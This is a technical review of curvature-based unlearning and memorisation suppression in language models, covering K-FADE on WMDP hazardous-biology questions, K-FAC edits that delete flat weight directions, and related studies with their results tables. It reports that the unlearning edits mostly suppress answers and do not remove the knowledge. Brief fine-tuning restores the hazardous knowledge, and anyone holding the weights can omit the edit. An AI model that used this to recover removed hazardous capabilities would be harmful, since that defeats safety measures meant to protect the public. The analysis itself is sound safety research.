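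Yet the final scores were often similar. With the negative preference optimisation objective, which limits how far the forget loss can push the model, Sophia scored 0.68 on TOFU and SOAP scored 0.69. With plain gradient difference on a model with 3 billion weights, SOAP led by 0.65 to 0.57 in one test and by 0.61 to 0.58 in another.

These algorithms estimate the covariance of the unlearning gradients, not the curvature of the retain set, so their results don't contradict the Phi-1.5 ablation. The results suggest that recomputing the gradient after each small step can correct some of the errors that a single large step would leave.

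### Fitting choices

McKinney and colleagues also tried fitting EK-FAC on the retain and forget sets together, which generally caused more damage to other behaviour than fitting it on the retain set alone. For example, a direction with a curvature of 1 on the forget set and 0.01 on the retain set is good for unlearning, and retain-set curvature gives it a multiplier of 100. If the forget set makes up a tenth of the combined data, the curvature becomes 0.109 and the multiplier falls to about 9, so the step relies more on directions that retained behaviour uses.

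Foster and colleagues accept this error to save time, because they then compute Fisher values for the full dataset only once. They argue that the forget set is usually too small to matter. That is true of most directions, but less so of those that only the forget set uses, which are the ones that matter for unlearning. In the same example, a forget set of 1% of the data would still double the curvature.

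Damping ranged from 10⁻¹⁴ with EK-FAC on WMDP to 10⁻⁸ with K-FAC on TOFU. As with influence functions, copying a value from one experiment to another is risky.

K-FADE also changes only the feed-forward layers, and on WMDP only those in layers 3 to 6. McKinney and colleagues restricted the layers on WMDP to reduce damage to other behaviour. With an exact matrix and a small step, restricting which weights change could never help. In the two-weight example, fixing the second weight leaves only the step (1, 0), so even the full matrix does no better than the diagonal. One possible reason the restriction works here is that K-FAC ignores links between layers, so changing fewer layers leaves fewer of those links to cause errors.

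On WMDP, the curvature was refitted at each of the eight steps. This avoids the outdated curvature that EWC relies on, but requires another pass over the retain set at every step. With a single step, as on TOFU, a developer can fit the curvature once and reuse it to try different step sizes and damping values.

### Suppression and removal

Nearly all of the lost accuracy on WMDP biology returned after only 200 steps of further fine-tuning. K-FADE resisted this recovery best when the new text came from Wikipedia, but not when it came from harmless biology papers.

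Wikipedia passages and harmless papers are unlikely to contain many of the answers, so the model probably still had most of the hazardous knowledge in its weights and didn't relearn it from the fine-tuning text. Low accuracy after unlearning is therefore poor evidence that the model has lost the knowledge, though it is evidence that the model no longer gives the answers.

Golatkar and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a deliberately superficial method. They deleted the part of an image classifier's final layer that produces one class. The network then got every image in that class wrong, although its other weights had not changed. To look for hidden information, they measured how quickly a network relearned the forgotten data and compared it with a network that had never seen the data. Several methods that passed the error test failed this one because their networks relearned the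 data almost at once. The WMDP experiments lack such a comparison, since nobody has a copy of Zephyr trained without the hazardous material.

A more accurate curvature matrix reduces the damage to other behaviour, but the edit can still be easy to reverse. This is because the Gauss-Newton step makes the forget text less likely with the smallest change in retained behaviour, and that objective does not require the information to be removed.

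The edit is also easy to reapply after fine-tuning. McKinney and colleagues saved the difference between the weights before and after unlearning and added it to the fine-tuned models. Biology accuracy fell again, even in models fine-tuned on part of the forget set, and K-FADE's saved edit worked better than those from RMU and ELM. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers could reapply the edit after each run, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

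## Removing memorised text by deleting flat directions

K-FADE needs a set of documents to forget. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) instead suppressed memorised text in general by deleting flat directions from the weights of a few layers. The edited language model stopped reciting most of the passages it had memorised, but it also got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts. In the larger of the paper's two language models, an edit that ignores curvature suppressed recitation about as well, so it is unclear how much of the effect depends on the curvature estimate.

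### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Earlier work linked memorisation to sharpness, not flatness. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2024), Garg, Ravikumar and Roy measured how far a network had memorised a training image by the curvature of the loss with respect to that input. Merullo and colleagues apply the same idea to the weights, reasoning that if a model has stored a passage exactly, a small change to the weights involved should stop it from reciting the passage correctly.

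A direction that is sharp for one memorised passage can be flatter than a shared direction when curvature is averaged over many examples. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 passages, and each memorised passage depends on its own direction, with a curvature of 100 on that passage and 0 on the others. The average curvature along that direction is 0.1. A direction that every passage depends on, with a curvature of 1 on each, has an average curvature of 1. The memorised direction is therefore a tenth as sharp as the shared one on average, even though it is 100 times as sharp on its own passage.

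Memorised directions could also look flat because the model is nearly certain of the text it reproduces. A nearly certain prediction adds little to the Fisher matrix, as in the two-class example used for EWC, so such a passage may add little curvature even along the direction it depends on. Merullo and colleagues did not measure the weight-space curvature of individual passages, so we cannot tell from their experiments which explanation is right.

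The paper's direct evidence comes from activations. At one layer of OLMo-2 7B, memorised text activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, and ordinary text activated the sharpest tenth 26% more strongly than memorised text did.

### The edit

For each weight matrix W that they edit, Merullo and colleagues do the following:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model to compute K-FAC's activation matrix A and gradient matrix B.
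2. Find the eigenvectors vⱼ of A, with eigenvalues αⱼ, and the eigenvectors uᵢ of B, with eigenvalues βᵢ.
3. Write W as a sum over pairs of eigenvectors, W = Σ Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
4. Rank the pairs by βᵢαⱼ, which is K-FAC's estimate of the curvature. Keep the highest-ranked pairs until their products add up to 60% of the total, and set Cᵢⱼ to zero for the rest.

In OLMo-2 7B, they edited two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. The method needs no forget set, but they used known memorised passages to choose the layers and the threshold.

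An edit that keeps 60% of the estimated curvature can still delete most of the matrix. For example, if A has eigenvalues 9 and 1 and B has eigenvalues 4 and 1, the four pairs of eigenvalues have products 36, 9, 4 and 1. The first product is 72% of the total, so the edit keeps that pair and deletes the other three. The deleted directions are flat only relative to the ones kept, and together they can account for up to 40% of the estimated curvature.

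The ranking also ignores Cᵢⱼ, the amount of the matrix that lies along each pair. *EigenDamage* (Wang, Grosse and colleagues, 2019) had already used these eigenvectors for pruning, but with the Optimal Brain Damage formula, which gives each pair a saliency of ½βᵢαⱼCᵢⱼ², the estimated rise in loss from deleting it. In the example, suppose C is 3 for the second pair and 1 for the first. The estimated rise is then 40.5 for the second pair and 18 for the first, yet the edit keeps the first. The public project *K-FAC Memorization Suppression* is meant to compare the two rankings on a smaller OLMo model, but so far it lists only expected results.

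### How much recitation the edit removes

The first test used passages from the training data. Given 64 tokens of each passage, the unedited model produced the next 48 exactly. Merullo and colleagues used half of these passages to choose settings and half for testing. In the second test, the model had to supply the last eight tokens of historical quotations, which they had not used to choose the settings.

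They compared the K-FAC edit with two others. BalancedSubnet (BSN) uses a forget set to learn which feed-forward weights to switch off. The other uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to split a matrix into pieces ordered by size, then deletes the smallest. It needs no data and amounts to magnitude pruning in a rotated set of coordinates. Of the terms in the saliency formula, the K-FAC edit uses only curvature and the SVD edit uses only size.

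| Model and edit | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations completed exactly | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| 7B, BSN | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| 7B, K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| 7B, SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| 1B, unedited | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.2 |
| 1B, BSN | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.4 |
| 1B, K-FAC | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.5 |
| 1B, SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.9 |

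Both K-FAC and SVD suppress unseen quotations far better than BSN does. On the 7B model, K-FAC and SVD differ by 1.4 percentage points on 512 quotations, well within sampling error. On the 1B model, K-FAC leads SVD by 12 points, more than four standard errors, so curvature seems to help there. But Merullo and colleagues tuned the two edits separately, and on the 7B model the best SVD edit changed layer 21 instead of layers 23 to 25, so the comparison reflects the choice of layers as well as the choice of directions.

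Merullo and colleagues suggest that SVD works because the largest pieces of a trained matrix line up with the sharp directions, but they did not test this directly.

Their vision experiment compares the two edits more cleanly, because both changed the same two layers. They trained an image classifier on ImageNet after giving 10% of the images random labels, which the network could learn only by memorising. Before editing, it gave 81.6% of those images their random label, and either edit reduced this to 3.5%. It gave the true label for 10.5% of them before editing, 66.5% after the K-FAC edit and 58.9% after the SVD edit. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7% with K-FAC and to 67.8% with SVD. The two edits suppressed the random labels equally, but the one that used curvature preserved more of the network's general learning about images.

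Exact recitation is easy to disrupt because one wrong token counts as a failure. If an edit caused independent errors on 7% of tokens, the model would complete only about 3% of the 48-token passages. The quotations are stronger evidence because they are shorter. The per-token error rate would have to be about 20% for exact completion of eight tokens to fall to 16.1%.

The edit does not remove all memorised text. Given the opening words of the first Harry Potter book, the edited 7B model wrongly placed Privet Drive in London, but it still completed the preamble to the US Constitution correctly. When Merullo and colleagues varied the position of the prompts, the average length of exact recitation rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim to have removed the memories, and they expect further training to bring some of them back.

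### Facts, arithmetic and logic

The edited 7B model's scores were 95% to 106% of the original model's on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions that came with a source text. They were 74% to 86% of the original's on questions that required recalling facts, and 66% to 74% on arithmetic. The next table gives accuracy on some of the individual tests.

| Test | Unedited | BSN | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
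| Trivia questions from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 76.6% | 64.8% |
| Trivia questions with a Wikipedia page | 76.0% | 70.8% | 72.0% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 61.0% | 44.7% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 27.2% | 11.6% |
| Counting objects | 62.4% | 45.6% | 39.6% |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 23.4% | 22.6% | 15.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, computer science | 26.1% | 25.1% | 26.3% |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 75.6% | 81.2% |

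The edited model kept only 40% of its score on multi-step sums, a larger loss than the summary range suggests. The damage was also fairly specific. Trivia scores fell by 13 points when the model had to rely on memory and by 4 when it could read the answer. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, mathematics scores fell by a third and computer science scores did not fall, so the format of the test cannot explain the difference.

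On one GSM8K problem, the edited model reasoned correctly but got the final addition wrong. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both the original and the edited model worked out 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, and both wrote the correct final sum, 20 + 80 + 160. The original model answered 260 and the edited one answered 220. Merullo and colleagues note that the two models' answers were not always so similar.

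The evidence that the edit improves reasoning is weaker. The gain on Boolean expressions is 12 questions out of 250, which could be chance. In Merullo and colleagues' example of an improvement, the edited model reaches the right answer by mistake. It wrongly evaluates "False or not (True)" as true, then groups the terms in the wrong order, which happens to correct the result.

BSN is a partial control for general damage. It raised perplexity slightly more than the K-FAC edit did but preserved far more factual recall and arithmetic, so a rise in perplexity of this size need not harm those skills as much as the K-FAC edit did. The control is only partial because BSN left most of the quotations intact. The SVD edit would have been a more informative comparison because it suppressed recitation about as well as K-FAC, but the tables of task results omit it.

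### The same edit with an exact Fisher matrix

The ranking relies on K-FAC's uncorrected eigenvalues, which caused much of the matrix error in the small digit networks described earlier. Errors near the 60% cut-off would change which pairs the edit keeps. An error in overall scale would not, nor would errors among the very flattest pairs, which the edit deletes regardless of their order. Merullo and colleagues did not try the EK-FAC correction or test the effect of deleting random directions.

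Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, avoided K-FAC's errors by computing each layer's Fisher matrix exactly, which is possible in small networks. They trained a ResNet-20 on photographs and 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels. Keeping only the 45 or so sharpest directions of the first layer preserved nearly all the accuracy on photographs, while accuracy on the noise images fell from 100% to below 30%, so the effect also occurs without K-FAC's errors. In the last layer, however, accuracy on both kinds of image rose and fell together, so deleting flat directions there did not selectively remove memorisation.

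The separation also depended on the data used to measure curvature. Bernstein and colleagues trained a second network on photographs, 10% of which had wrong labels. Deleting flat directions across the whole network suppressed the wrong labels when they measured curvature only on correctly labelled images. When they included the mislabelled images, the separation broke down.

These experiments only partly support the idea that each memorised example has its own direction, which is flat on average. The noise images contributed mostly to the flat directions of the first layer, but they were not independent of one another. Deleting the nine sharpest directions of a single noise image lowered accuracy on the whole set from 100% to 75.6%. Deleting the sharpest directions of one mislabelled photograph barely affected the others, but mislabelled photographs contributed to sharp and flat directions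 in the same proportion as correctly labelled ones.

Bernstein and colleagues also studied small transformers that had memorised a set of regression tasks. Deleting flat directions from one feed-forward layer made the model worse on the memorised tasks and better on new ones, recovering about half the generalisation it had lost during overtraining. In every other layer, the same edit made the model worse on both sets of tasks.

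A linear model shows how useful skills can get mixed up with memorised noise. Its inputs contain useful features and d random ones with variance 1, which help only to memorise errors in the labels. With n training examples, after subtracting the number of useful features, a useful feature has a sharp direction of its own only if its variance is greater than

1 + √(d/n)

With 100 random features and n = 400, the threshold is 1.5. A useful feature with a variance of 1.2 falls below it and mixes with the noise in the flat directions, so deleting those directions also removes part of the feature. When few labels are wrong, the model predicts best if it keeps all the directions.

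### Moving along flat directions without deleting them

Flat directions can also hold new information. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) taught Llama 3 8B 3,000 new facts while changing its weights only along directions that K-FAC estimated to be flat. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 73.5% to 76.0%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts lowered it to 50.0%. The model kept its general abilities reasonably well even when the permitted directions contained about half the estimated curvature, similar to the share that Merullo and colleagues deleted.

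The two studies used different models and edited different matrices, but the quadratic approximation suggests why their edits affected arithmetic differently. Moving the weights by 0.1 along a direction with a curvature of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.0005. Deleting a component of size 3 along the same direction raises it by 0.45, 900 times as much. Deleting a large component can therefore harm the model even when the direction is flat enough for small changes to be safe.

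Ikram and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether a better matrix would help. They taught a small digit classifier to recognise clothing while trying to preserve its accuracy on digits. Protecting the sharp directions of the exact Hessian worked best. The Gauss-Newton matrix did almost as well, and K-FAC and EK-FAC came reasonably close to it. Correcting the eigenvalues might therefore change Merullo and colleagues' results only slightly, although choosing which directions to delete could require a more accurate matrix than choosing where to make small changes.

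### Memorised text or rarely used skills

Merullo and colleagues conclude that curvature separates the weights that support recitation from those that support general skills, and that facts and arithmetic rely on narrow, specialised directions. They say they can only speculate about why facts and arithmetic are fragile, and that some flat directions may contain precise and sophisticated mechanisms. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary by the same researchers, describes flat directions as holding memorised content "and other rarely-used patterns".

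That wording allows two explanations. Arithmetic might get worse because the model has memorised individual sums, much as it memorises passages. Or the model might have a general method for addition that few training tokens use, so the method's directions look flat on average and the edit deletes them along with the memorised text.

The results for facts fit both explanations. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, while accuracy on a rare one, a company's chief executive, fell by 78% of its original value. The larger drop could be because rare facts depend on rarely used directions, or because a model has to memorise them.

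Changing the text used to measure curvature could help distinguish between the explanations for arithmetic. Suppose addition uses a direction with a curvature of 10 on arithmetic, which makes up 1% of the text, and 0 on the rest. The average curvature is then 0.1. Increasing arithmetic to 10% of the text would raise the average to 1 and make the edit more likely to keep the direction. Researchers could then test the edited model on sums not in the text. The extra arithmetic should protect these new sums too if the model has a general method, but should mostly protect the sums in the text if the model has stored each one separately.

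A second test would show whether recitation is easier to break than other behaviour. Researchers could delete random directions, small singular values or directions ranked by EK-FAC from the same layers until perplexity reached 22.8 in each case, and compare recitation, facts and arithmetic. If random deletion also stopped most recitation, the fall to 3.4% would be weak evidence that memorised text is concentrated in flat directions. Bernstein and colleagues included SVD and random directions as controls in their image experiments, but they give no figures for the difference, and results from small image classifiers may not apply to language models.
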